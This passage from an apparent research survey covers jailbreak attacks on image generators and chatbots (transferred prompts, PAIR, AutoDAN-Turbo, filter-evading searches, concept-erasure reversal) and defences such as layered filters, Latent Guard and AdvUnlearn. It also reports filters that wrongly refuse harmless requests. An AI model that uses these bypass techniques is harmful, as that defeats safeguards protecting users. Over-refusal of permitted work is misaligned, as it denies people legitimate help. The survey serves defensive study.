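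*Mind the Gap* found much more transfer. Its prompts, prepared entirely on surrogates, succeeded on GPT-Image-2 in 26.7% of cases under one judge and 40.0% under Q16. The paper counted a success if the judge called any of four pictures unsafe, which is a looser test than asking people to confirm an explicit violation. The 40.0% could be too high or too low, because White Circle found that Q16 makes errors in both directions. On pictures from GPT-Image-2, Q16 missed 81% of the explicit nudity, while 72% of the pictures it flagged for graphic violence were false alarms. *Mind the Gap* shows that prompts from open models sometimes work on GPT-Image-2, but people would need to label its pictures to establish how often.

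Prompts can also move from one commercial service to another. *TYPO* tested this for harmful text drawn inside pictures. On the service that it had searched, its attack succeeded for 91% to 96% of requests from one standard collection. The same prompts then worked on the other services without further changes:

| Prompts prepared on | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 5.0 Lite | Qwen-Image-2 |
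|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66% | | 74% | 81% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 57% | 72% | | 78% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 68% | 76% | 83% | |

GPT-5 evaluated the pictures, and its judgments matched a manual review in more than 95% of cases. Prompts developed against other services worked least often on GPT-Image-2, where more than half still succeeded.

These rates are probably so much higher than those for nudity because the services share a weakness in blocking harmful text inside images. In a preliminary test with a Gemini image model, asking for harmful text as a picture instead of an ordinary reply raised the share of requests it fulfilled by an average of 43.8 percentage points. Companies have spent years blocking nude pictures and have had much less time to deal with legible instructions in posters. A prompt that exploits this shared weakness doesn't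 need to be closely tailored to any one service.

### How suffixes fared between chatbots

The best-known claim of transfer in this field concerns language models. Zou and colleagues developed adversarial suffixes on Vicuna and related open models, then tried them on the commercial chatbots of 2023. With several suffixes per request, they succeeded on almost 90% of requests to GPT-3.5, about 50% to GPT-4 and about 2% to Claude 2. They suggested that the OpenAI models were easier targets because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

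However, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later tested such suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models whose safety training used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, often resisted even suffixes made specifically for them. Models that had only learned to imitate safe answers were much easier to attack.

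Attacks on image systems also had strong early results, followed by weak ones on better-protected targets. In both fields, attacks seem to transfer best between systems with something in common, which was training text for chatbots and may be a CLIP encoder for image generators. To transfer, a suffix has to produce the same change of behaviour in a second chatbot, whose safety training may have been different. A prompt for an image generator, by contrast, usually keeps much of its meaning on a second generator, and fails because a different filter detects it.

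### Borrowing methods from language models

An attacker can also borrow a method instead of a finished prompt. Many attacks on chatbots use one language model to write prompts, another to score the answers, and the scores to guide the next attempt. Nothing in this procedure requires the target to answer in text. *TYPO* compared several such methods with attacks designed for image generators, giving each the task of getting harmful text into a picture:

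| Method | Designed for | GPT-Image-2 | Average of four services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | | 0% | 12.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | image generators | 13% | 25.3% |
| Inception | image generators | 19% | 24.0% |
| JailFuzzer | image generators | 61% | 61.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | language models | 23% | 32.3% |
| PAIR | language models | 46% | 54.5% |
| TAP | language models | 59% | 62.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | language models | 83% | 81.3% |

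AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it runs, did better than every older attack on image generators. The task favoured chatbot attacks like this one, because written instructions on a poster are close to what such attacks normally try to produce, while SneakyPrompt normally tries to produce a forbidden scene. The methods could also make repeated attempts, and AutoDAN-Turbo took about 13 rounds on average to find a successful prompt. It is not known whether it would do as well at producing a forbidden scene.

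The evidence on forbidden scenes is mixed. Curiosity-driven red-teaming worked on White Circle's local test once it had a better judge, but only under the permissive filter. RISE got some violations from every service, using a search adapted from ShinkaEvolve, in which language models improve computer programs. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used the same search to evolve single prompts instead of strategies, the success rate on their local test fell from 3.7% to 0.9%, probably because the prompts became too similar to one another.

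Wang and colleagues borrowed ready-made chatbot jailbreak phrases for their study of step-by-step editing, but the phrases rarely worked on image services.

The evidence for transfer is therefore stronger for search methods than for the prompts they find, except where several services share the same weakness. However, repeating the search on each service takes more queries. DREAM's existing prompts succeeded 0.8% of the time on DALL-E 3 without a new search. RISE first used 2,500 queries on the same service, and 24.4% of its prompts then succeeded, as judged by Gemini.

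## Filters, rewriting and access limits around the generator

In White Circle's experiment, a stricter filter stopped every attack with no change to the generator. An operator can put several such checks around a generator without retraining it. The first is usually the one that needs the least computation, often a word list. A trained classifier or a language model comes next, perhaps followed by a rewriter. An image checker then examines the finished picture, and the operator can monitor an account's requests over time. These checks use different information, so they tend to fail on different attacks.

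### Word lists and text classifiers

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed word. It takes very little compute, but it misses synonyms and misspellings. A text classifier scores the whole prompt, so it can catch "parasol" when umbrellas are banned if its training examples were varied enough.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 12,251 forbidden prompts for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and removed near-duplicates and those that didn't produce the intended content. They ran the remaining 6,432 prompts, which covered 14 categories from violence to copied logos, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator then three years old. Without a filter, 79% of the prompts produced a forbidden picture at least once in two tries. A word-list filter reduced this to 12%, and a text classifier to about 25%.

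They then rewrote 700 of the prompts with five published attacks. The table shows the share of prompts that still yielded at least one forbidden picture in two tries, according to an automatic judge:

| Attack | Word list | Text classifier | Detector for sexual pictures | Q16 image checker | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 19% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 64% | 23% | 76% | 58% | 5% |
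| SneakyPrompt | 17% | 40% | 71% | 53% | 9% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 10% | 27% | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| Perception-guided | 22% | 27% | 75% | 57% | 5% |
| Metaphor-based | 41% | 52% | 79% | 54% | 25% |

MMA-Diffusion's gibberish gets past the word list but barely helps against the classifier. Metaphors are harder for the classifier to catch because they only hint at the forbidden content. Some of the same researchers developed the metaphor-based attack, which did best when all four filters were active.

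The 2% in the first row overstates how well the word list works, because Zhang and colleagues built the list from the benchmark's own prompts. For most categories they took the 20 most frequent risky words, and for politicians, logos and cartoon characters they took every name that occurred. A ready-made list did far worse in tests by Jin and colleagues, missing 84% of harmful prompts. The custom list also contains everyday words such as "store", "messy" and "ants", so a service that used it would reject harmless prompts containing those words.

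### Checking the generator's own embedding

A filter that uses a different tokeniser from the generator can miss a word that still affects the image. Checking the vectors that the generator will use can reduce this mismatch.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, did this by adding a small network to CLIP's text encoder. The operator supplies a list of banned concepts, and the network computes one vector for each concept and one for the prompt. The prompt's vector depends on the concept under test, because cross-attention gives more weight to the related tokens. When the concept is "umbrella", "parasol" counts for more than "street". The rule is

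```
block the prompt if  1 − cos( h_c , h_p|c ) < γ  for any banned concept c
```

Here h_c is the concept's vector, h_p|c is the prompt's vector for that concept, and γ is a threshold. If γ is 0.4 and the distance between "umbrella" and a prompt about a parasol is 0.25, the service blocks the prompt.

To produce training data for the network, a language model wrote prompts containing each banned concept, then removed the concept and left the rest unchanged. Training moved each concept's vector towards the prompts that contained it and away from the harmless versions. Without the harmless versions, the score for recognising synonyms fell from 0.91 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

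The next table gives the share of correct verdicts for concepts that were on the banned list but not in the training data. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

| Filter | Banned word present | Synonym | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The language model was small and is now outdated. It took 0.38 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard added about a millisecond when checking 578 concepts.

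The adversarial test favoured Latent Guard because the attack searched for text with almost the same CLIP embedding as the forbidden prompt, and the guard examines that embedding. An attacker who knew about the guard would instead look for text that still produces an umbrella but moves the guard's vector past the threshold. The guard also depends on how complete its list of banned concepts is. Removing half the list lowered its accuracy from 79% to 60% on prompts from another collection. The guard was trained on one encoder's vectors, so a generator with a different encoder needs a new version, though training took only about half an hour on one graphics card.

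GuardT2I, another defence, translates the prompt's embedding back into plain text for a filter to check. If a nonsense word steers the generator towards birds, the translation should refer to birds. Neither method is well suited to catching visual look-alikes, because the embedding of a prompt for white paint represents paint, even if viewers will take the result for milk.

### Language models as guards and rewriters

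A language model can follow a written policy and interpret a whole sentence, including indirect descriptions. Current services depend heavily on such models, and ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses two of them to check requests. OpenAI says the system analyses the typed prompt and the input pictures together, which matters for edits whose parts are harmless separately but harmful in combination.

OpenAI tested this system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. This last rate was 1.41% for a second model, Flare, and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. The main model's rate of forbidden pictures was 0.52% for sexual content and 2.86% for wrongdoing, such as help with crimes.

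Guards built on language models also miss some harmful prompts. The tests in *Mind the Gap* showed that these guards interpret negation literally, but the generator may still draw what the prompt says to leave out.

A rewriter changes the request instead of accepting or rejecting it. In one example from Villa and colleagues, DALL-E 3 turned a harsh description of a suffering child into a much gentler one, which cut the text's harmfulness score by 98% but kept a similar theme. Rewriting protects the service without a refusal, but it can also spoil a legitimate request. For example, an aid organisation that wants a truthful illustration of a famine may get an image of a sad child in soft light, with no explanation of the change.

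### Checking the finished picture

An image checker can catch an attack that uses a disguised prompt, because the attack succeeds only if the forbidden content appears in the picture. If milk is banned, for example, the checker can flag the white liquid in a glass even though the prompt asked for paint. But it can recognise only the kinds of content it was designed to detect.

Stable Diffusion's developers released the model openly but obscured how its original safety filter worked and documented it poorly. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that it tried to block sexual content but ignored violence and gore. They argued that developers should publish and document such filters fully so that outsiders can find and fix the gaps.

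Later checkers were often just as specialised. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the detector for sexual pictures recognised 98% of explicit pictures but under 3% of those showing weapons or fighting. Q16 recognised 79% of those showing weapons or fighting but only 11% of the explicit ones. Neither was good at detecting copied logos.

A small vision-language model covered more subjects. It recognised 71% of forbidden pictures when given only a definition of each category, and 92% when the researchers specified which visual details to look for. For pictures of illegal trade, the rate rose from 2% to 86%. A market stall selling watches, for example, looks ordinary to a viewer who doesn't know the watches are fake. An operator rarely knows which details to specify, since the attacker's prompt may omit or disguise them.

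Zhang and colleagues concluded that forbidden content is easier to detect in prompts than in pictures. But in the tests described in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image check caught more forbidden pictures in instant mode (87.3%) than the prompt check would have (77.2%). The results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues combined narrow, older image checkers with a word list made for their own prompts, while OpenAI used a large model that can reason about many kinds of content.

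### How much several layers add

Suppose a service has three checks, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss

```
0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001
```

or 0.1% of attacks. If all three fail on the same inputs, they miss 10%, no better than one check alone. A small overlap is enough to ruin the calculation. If half of each check's misses come from one trick that fools all three, the combined rate is about 5%, fifty times the independent figure.

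OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 allow a rough test of whether its prompt and image checks fail independently. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 of 685 forbidden pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of those 87, or 69%, slightly less than the 77% it caught overall. Together the checks missed 3.9%, while independent checks with the same individual rates would have missed 2.9%. In thinking mode they missed 12.5% together, against 12.0% for independent checks. The two checks therefore shared only slightly more misses than independent checks would have.

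Those tests used a fixed set of prompts. An attacker can search for inputs on which all the checks fail, so the overlap in their failures matters more than their average performance. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search. A language model proposes prompts meant to get past all the layers at once. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, selecting for prompts that both bypass the checks and produce harmful pictures. The average success rate across 14 generators and 17 safety modules was 85.6%. Earlier attacks that had worked on single layers mostly failed against several layers together.

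An average over so many systems is a poor guide to any one of them. RISE later got far lower rates on commercial services, though it used different content and a stricter judge. But the averaged result shows that the multiplication above can be badly wrong when an attacker optimises against the whole system.

### Hiding information and limiting requests

Many attacks also depend on what the service reveals and how often attackers can query it. Villa and colleagues propose six inexpensive countermeasures to the weaknesses they found in DALL-E.

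One defense is to disguise response times. Random delays aren't enough, because an attacker can repeat a request and look at the fastest refusal. Villa and colleagues suggest delaying each refusal by a time drawn from those of successful requests, so that refusing a prompt takes as long as generating a picture. The service can also remember rejected prompts for a limited period and refuse them again at once. This stops an attacker from timing the same prompt repeatedly or, on a service whose verdicts vary, from getting it accepted on a later try.

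Two other measures keep internal information from users. A service should send the browser only what the interface needs and delete the rewritten prompt from the conversation once the generator has used it. A language model can't leak text that is no longer in its context, even if an attacker gets it to ignore its rules. The service can restore the prompt when the user asks for a variation of the picture.

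The remaining proposals are to translate prompts from poorly covered languages before filtering, and to use the same filters on all of a company's image models. Translation stopped most of the political prompts that Choi and colleagues tested. Villa and colleagues checked that the response times fit standard probability distributions, but they didn't test the six measures against attackers.

An operator can also look for suspicious sequences of requests. SneakyPrompt, for instance, sends many similar prompts, some of which the service rejects and others it accepts. Villa and colleagues suggest looking for both the similarity between prompts and the mix of rejections and acceptances. They warn that a well-funded attacker can switch accounts or network addresses, and that monitoring raises privacy problems. Monitoring could also flag innocent users, since someone who revises a prompt ten times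 to improve a picture of a bicycle also sends ten similar requests.

Monitoring works best against attacks that learn from the service's answers. An attack prepared on surrogate models may need only one request, and rewording a prompt by hand may take only a few. OpenAI uses a slower form of monitoring for misuse involving dangerous biology, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing misuse and sometimes suspend accounts. Such limits can't stop someone who runs an open generator on their own computer and can remove its filters.

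### Harmless requests that get refused

A filter that blocks everything is perfectly secure, so a detection rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. Useful figures come from a study of filters for chatbots. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, paired 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on the same topics and gave them to six filters. Four of the results, without any jailbreak, were:

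| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| o3, a reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 7.2 s |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |

PromptGuard caught every harmful request because it flagged every request. The 14% for o3 is more typical of the trade-off, in which catching a few more harmful requests means many more false alarms. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult, such as one for the history of bomb technology, so ordinary users would be refused less often than these rates.

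Adding checks can increase the share of harmless requests refused. If three checks each refuse 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they refuse 14.3%. If they all refuse the same requests, the total stays at 5%. Checks with independent errors therefore catch more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests.

Few public figures show how often image services wrongly refuse requests. OpenAI's reports on Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no overall rate. When Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a prompt filter, it flagged 55% of ordinary image prompts, which would be far too high for a consumer product.

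Complaints from developers illustrate the problem but can't measure it. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's forum, one user reports that the service blocked pictures of sleepwear, and another describes similar trouble with a virtual clothes try-on tool. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh reports refusals from an older Google model even with every adjustable filter switched off. If that report is accurate, either the model itself refused or Google had other checks that customers couldn't change.

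### The same defences around a chatbot

A chatbot service can have the same arrangement, with one filter for the request and another for the answer. Research on chatbot jailbreaks has often tested the model alone. Xin and colleagues added the filters and measured how many attempts neither check caught. On GPT-4o, the results for five attacks were:

| Attack | Success without filters | Passed OpenAI's moderation tool | Passed LlamaGuard | Passed o3 |
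|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| TAP | 41% | 35% | 28% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM | 76% | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| Crescendo | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

PAIR and TAP use a language model to improve the prompt, CodeChameleon turns the request into a programming task, ReNeLLM hides it in a scenario, and Crescendo builds up to it over several messages. The last three columns show bypass rates, which include attempts that produced nothing harmful. These rates may also understate how often attackers could get past the filters, because the attackers had not adapted their prompts to them. Studies of chatbots tended to leave out the filters, while many studies of image attacks counted the prompts that passed the filters but did not check the pictures.

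The CodeChameleon results show why checking the output is valuable. LlamaGuard flagged 39% of the disguised requests but 85% of GPT-4o's answers to them, because the harmful content was visible in the answers. Output checks had lower detection rates for some other attacks, partly because many of those attempts failed and produced nothing harmful to detect.

Output checks are easier to fit into an image service than a chatbot. Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a filter has to judge unfinished text or make the user wait. An image service can hold back the finished picture until a checker has examined all of it. A seven-second check would be annoying in a conversation, but it matters less when the picture itself takes ten seconds or more. Images are harder to interpret, though, because a checker may have to infer from the pixels what a written answer would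 state outright.

Filters for forbidden content do little against prompt injection, because the injected instructions may be for something acceptable, such as adding a bottle of lemonade. Developers of language models instead try to separate instructions from data. One approach, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to put the operator's instructions above the user's and to treat text from web pages or files as information rather than commands. Another is to restrict an agent's privileges. An agent that makes posters may need to search the web, but it doesn't need access to the user's mail.

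Both approaches make sense for a prompt rewriter or an image agent, where a language model receives text from several parties. Neither applies to a generator on its own, which has no instructions to rank or tools to remove. They also don't stop a user who finds a request that complies with the rules but still produces the forbidden picture, as in the negation attack on DALL-E 3.

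## Removing unwanted concepts from the generator itself

Anyone who downloads a generator can switch off the filters around it, so developers who release a model's weights need to change what the generator itself can produce. They can leave unwanted images out of the training data, steer the generator away from a concept while it produces an image, or retrain a finished generator to erase the concept.

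Researchers have tested these methods mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results from before 2025 are outdated, but current methods build on the same designs and still have some of the same weaknesses.

### Filtering the training data

A generator should have trouble drawing what it has never seen, so the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit pictures from its training data. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report that the new training took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time. They ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the I2P prompts, and an automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

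Filtering probably fell short because filters miss some unwanted pictures. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, mention LAION-400M, a public collection of pictures and captions that still contained many offensive pictures after standard filtering. The text encoder can also reintroduce concepts that the filter removed. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, note that the developers of version 2.0 used the filtered data to train the drawing network but not the text encoder.

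Some evidence suggests that filtering training data makes a commercial service harder to attack. In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) counted how many tokens they had to change in each prompt to get a violent image from a service. They changed an average of 35.5 tokens for DALL-E 2, whose developers had filtered its training data, and 5.25 for Midjourney. But DALL-E 2 also checked prompts and images, so the filtered data may explain only part of the difference.

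Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such material, because a model that has learned nothing about a subject can't recognise and avoid it. Filtering the training data also does little to stop a generator from combining things it learned separately. A generator that can draw the mayor and can draw a football scarf can probably draw the mayor wearing the scarf, even if it was never trained on such a picture.

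### Steering away from a concept while drawing

Schramowski and colleagues' own method, Safe Latent Diffusion, leaves the weights alone and changes the guidance formula, so that it also subtracts the contribution of an unwanted concept:

```
ε_safe = ε(z) + s · [ ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ ]
γ      = μ · [ ε(z, u) − ε(z) ]
```

As before, z is the latent, c the prompt's embedding and s the guidance strength. The new symbol u is the embedding of a text that names the unwanted concept, so the network now makes three noise predictions at each step instead of two. The bracket in γ is the unwanted concept's contribution.

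The weight μ controls where the subtraction applies. For each value in the latent, the software compares the prediction for the prompt with the prediction for the unwanted concept. If the prompt's prediction is higher by at least a set threshold, μ is 0 and nothing is subtracted. Otherwise μ grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1.

In the earlier guidance example, the network predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, giving a guided value of 0.50. Suppose the unwanted concept is "umbrella" and the network predicts 0.30 for it at the same point. With the method's medium setting, μ is 1 and γ is 0.10, so the guided value becomes 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.10) = −0.25, which moves the picture away from an umbrella at that point. If the prediction for "umbrella" is only 0.20, μ is 0 and the guided value stays at 0.50.

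Most settings also skip the first few steps so the picture keeps its overall composition. Schramowski and colleagues made ten pictures for each I2P prompt and labeled them with two automatic classifiers. The share of pictures labeled inappropriate fell from 39% to 29% at the weakest of four settings and to 9% at the strongest. The researchers believe most of the remaining 9% were false alarms.

Picture quality fell slightly. FID, a statistical distance between generated pictures and real ones (lower is better), rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting. People rated at least 60% of the pictures as good as or better than the originals. But the protection is a few lines of code in the drawing loop, and someone who runs the generator at home can delete them.

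### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues wanted protection that would survive a download. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts with two copies of the generator. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher. Training changes the other until its prediction for the unwanted concept matches this target:

```
ε_new(x, c)  →  ε_old(x) − η · [ ε_old(x, c) − ε_old(x) ]
```

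Here x is a partly denoised picture, c is the name of the concept, ε_new is the prediction of the copy being trained, and ε_old is the prediction of the frozen original. The first term on the right is the original's prediction without any text. The bracket is the change that the concept's name makes to that prediction. The minus sign reverses this change, and η sets its strength.

If the original model predicts 0.20 without text and 0.30 for "umbrella", the target with η = 1 is 0.10. After training, the word "umbrella" steers the generator away from umbrellas. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs only the concept's name, because the model generates its own training images.

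The developer also chooses which weights to change. Changing only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt enters, mainly affects prompts that contain the concept's name, which suits removing an artist's style. Changing the other weights suppresses the concept more generally, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

On the I2P prompts, ESD cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the version trained on filtered data. Erasing whole objects was harder. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but the rate for the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When ESD was used to erase churches, the classifier still recognised them in 54.2% of pictures, and sometimes only the crosses were missing. A larger η removes more of the concept but does more damage to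 other concepts. With η = 10, ESD removed 92% of the nudity instead of 83%, but accuracy on ordinary objects dropped by 34% instead of 7%.

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users couldn't get around the method even with access to the weights, which would make an erased model safe to distribute. Several teams tested that claim within months.

### Why the ability often remains

The weak point is that the training target contains the concept's name. The generator is trained on how to respond to the embedding of "umbrella", but not directly on the many other embeddings that might lead to an umbrella. Most of the weights are also still needed to draw handles, fabric and curved shapes in other images. The easiest way to meet the target may therefore be to disconnect the word and leave the generator otherwise able to draw umbrellas.

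Pham and colleagues tested this idea on ESD and six other methods. They gave each erased model a few pictures of the missing object and, without changing any weights, searched for an embedding that made the model draw the object when it replaced a word in the prompt. For ESD, a classifier recognised the erased objects in 0.2% of pictures when the prompt used the ordinary name and in 60.1% when it used the new embedding, compared with 77.9% for the original generator. For parachutes, the rate rose from 0% to 94.2%. All seven methods failed to some degree, and Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure was probably acting as a kind of input filter.

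Pham and colleagues tested whether the search had taught the model the object afresh. They tried the same search on things that were poorly represented in a generator's training data, and on a small generator trained without any examples of one of the ten handwritten digits. It worked much worse in both cases, which is the best evidence that the erased ability had remained in the weights. The result also suggests that leaving pictures out of the training data removes a concept more thoroughly than erasing it afterwards, provided the filter finds them.

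### Tests with typed prompts

A learned vector isn't text, so an attacker can't type it into a service. Three attacks from 2023 searched for ordinary tokens that would have the same effect.

Ring-A-Bell, an attack by Hsu and colleagues, uses only a text encoder and does not query the erased generator. It takes pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "a man under an umbrella" and "a man under a tree", and averages the differences between their embeddings to get a general vector for the concept. It then adds this vector to a prompt's embedding and searches for tokens whose embedding is close to the sum.

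Hsu and colleagues tried this on 95 prompts for nudity, generating one picture for each. The success rate on ESD rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, or to 55.8% when a success by any of three versions of the attack counted. On the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, it rose from 2.1% to 42.1%. Part of the increase is unrelated to erasure, since the rate on the unprotected generator also rose, from 52.6% to 93.7%, because the new prompts were much stronger requests for the concept.

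UnlearnDiffAtk uses the erased generator against itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, look for three to five tokens that, placed in front of the prompt, lower the generator's error in predicting noise added to a picture of the erased object, the same measure that Du and colleagues later used. The search needs the weights and about half an hour per prompt. These are the results for 50 prompts per object on ESD and on Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method:

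| Erased object | ESD, plain prompt | ESD, attack | Forget-Me-Not, plain prompt | Forget-Me-Not, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 60% | 52% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 36% | 42% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 24% | 40% | 98% |

*Prompting4Debugging* (2023) describes the third attack, which searches for prompts that make the erased model's noise predictions match those of the original. The tests started with prompts for which ESD had not generated the erased concept in three tries. After the search, at least one of three images showed the concept for 66.6% of prompts about nudity, 56.6% of those about cars and 72.7% of those about French horns. These figures combine two variants of the attack.

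In a control from the same study, inserting random tokens without any search brought back cars for 22.7% of the prompts, and shuffling the words did so for 22.5%. If random changes work that often, erasure must depend heavily on the exact wording. *Prompting4Debugging* similarly concludes that ESD may only separate certain words from the pictures they used to produce.

### Training against the attack

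Erasure can fail on prompts that the training never covered. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which searches for such prompts during training. Each round uses an attack to search for an input that brings the concept back in the current model, then trains the model with ESD's target to erase the concept for that input too.

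The simplest version damaged ordinary pictures badly, so they added a second requirement. On 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, the new model must keep predicting the same noise as the original. They also moved the training from the drawing network to the text encoder. The table shows how each choice affected nudity erasure, with UnlearnDiffAtk as the test:

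| Method | Part that training changed | Attack success | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | none | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | drawing network | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with attacks in training | drawing network | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | drawing network | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

ESD on the text encoder looks safest, but its pictures are so poor that the low attack success rate means little. AdvUnlearn on the text encoder is somewhat less robust, but its picture quality is nearly normal. The CLIP score between pictures and prompts still fell from 0.311 to 0.290, and the 1,000 rounds of training, at 79 seconds each, take about 22 hours on one graphics card.

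The protection is also weaker against attackers who don't restrict themselves to text. When Pham and colleagues searched for a new vector, they could still bring back nudity in 39.4% of cases and parachutes in 48%, while UnlearnDiffAtk brought back parachutes in 14%.

Zhang and colleagues showed that their AdvUnlearn text encoder can be plugged into other generators that use CLIP, which they count as an advantage. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut attack success from 95.7% to 16.2%. But a user of a downloadable model could presumably remove the defence by putting the original CLIP encoder back, since that encoder is public and the drawing network is unchanged. AdvUnlearn therefore makes most sense where the operator controls the software, or as one part of a defence that also changes the drawing network.

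### Robust erasure since 2025

Researchers have continued to develop new erasure defences and new ways to test them. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that many methods still reuse ESD's training target. *TEA* (2026), which also edits the text encoder, finds that methods that do so resist attacks better than others, and extends the approach to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Testers have moved away from words. *GRACE* (2026) reports that an attack that searches for embeddings restores more of the erased concepts than Ring-A-Bell does in several models. *VisualErase* (2026) describes TINA+, an attack that recovers concepts without using any text, so cutting the link from words to a concept can't stop it.

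Another test checks whether the erased generator will complete the erased object in a picture that the original generator has half finished. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), a new method called HiRM let the object return in 9.4% of cases. When the experimenters instead added extra noise during generation, the rate was 7.0%. The rate was 42.7% for UCE, an older method, and between 21% and 37% for versions of ESD. HiRM also kept 81.1% accuracy on unrelated concepts, while two other robust methods dropped to about 52%.

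Despite this progress, *AEGIS* (2026) still calls erasing concepts robustly without damaging a model's other abilities an unsolved problem. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that erasure needs adapting to recent generator designs, and *Obliviate* (2026) says that researchers have explored erasure much less for models that produce a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text.

Input pictures offer yet another way around erased words. In March 2026, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REFORGE*, tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by supplying a picture together with the plain prompt. Their attack starts from a reference picture of the erased concept and reduces it to rough strokes of colour. It then adjusts the strokes on a surrogate model until their latent resembles that of the reference picture, with most changes in the regions where the concept should appear. The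 attacker needs no access to the erased model's weights. Each cell gives the success rate for the prompt alone, then with the picture:

| Erasure method | Nudity | Parachute | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.0% / 65.3% | 15.6% / 93.3% | 58.3% / 64.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.7% / 62.7% | 4.4% / 57.8% | 14.6% / 20.8% |
| MACE | 24.0% / 14.7% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 83.3% / 83.3% |

AdvUnlearn's result fits its design. It protects the text encoder, which the picture bypasses to reach the drawing network. MACE, which edits the drawing network, mostly resisted the pictures, although it had already failed to erase Van Gogh's style.

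The strokes in REFORGE keep the layout and rough colours of a picture that shows the concept, so they already give the generator part of the image the attack is trying to produce. Zou and colleagues didn't report results for the strokes alone, before the search adjusts them. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the attack's success comes from the search and how much comes from showing the generator a rough picture of the concept, such as a parachute.

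### Compared with refusals and unlearning in language models

Chatbot developers usually rely on refusal training, which leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a chatbot that declines to give a bread recipe can explain the rule and suggest something else. An image generator that has had a concept erased can only draw a different picture. If the erased concept is umbrellas, someone who asks for a woman with an umbrella may get a woman in the rain without one, and may blame the wording of the prompt.

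Developers have some control over the replacement. Kumari (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains the generator to draw a chosen "anchor" concept instead, which could be a plain hat in place of the umbrella. ESD sets no anchor and, according to *All but One* (2023), tends to replace an erased concept with something completely unrelated. With either method, developers still need a filter to recognise the request if they want the user to get an explanation.

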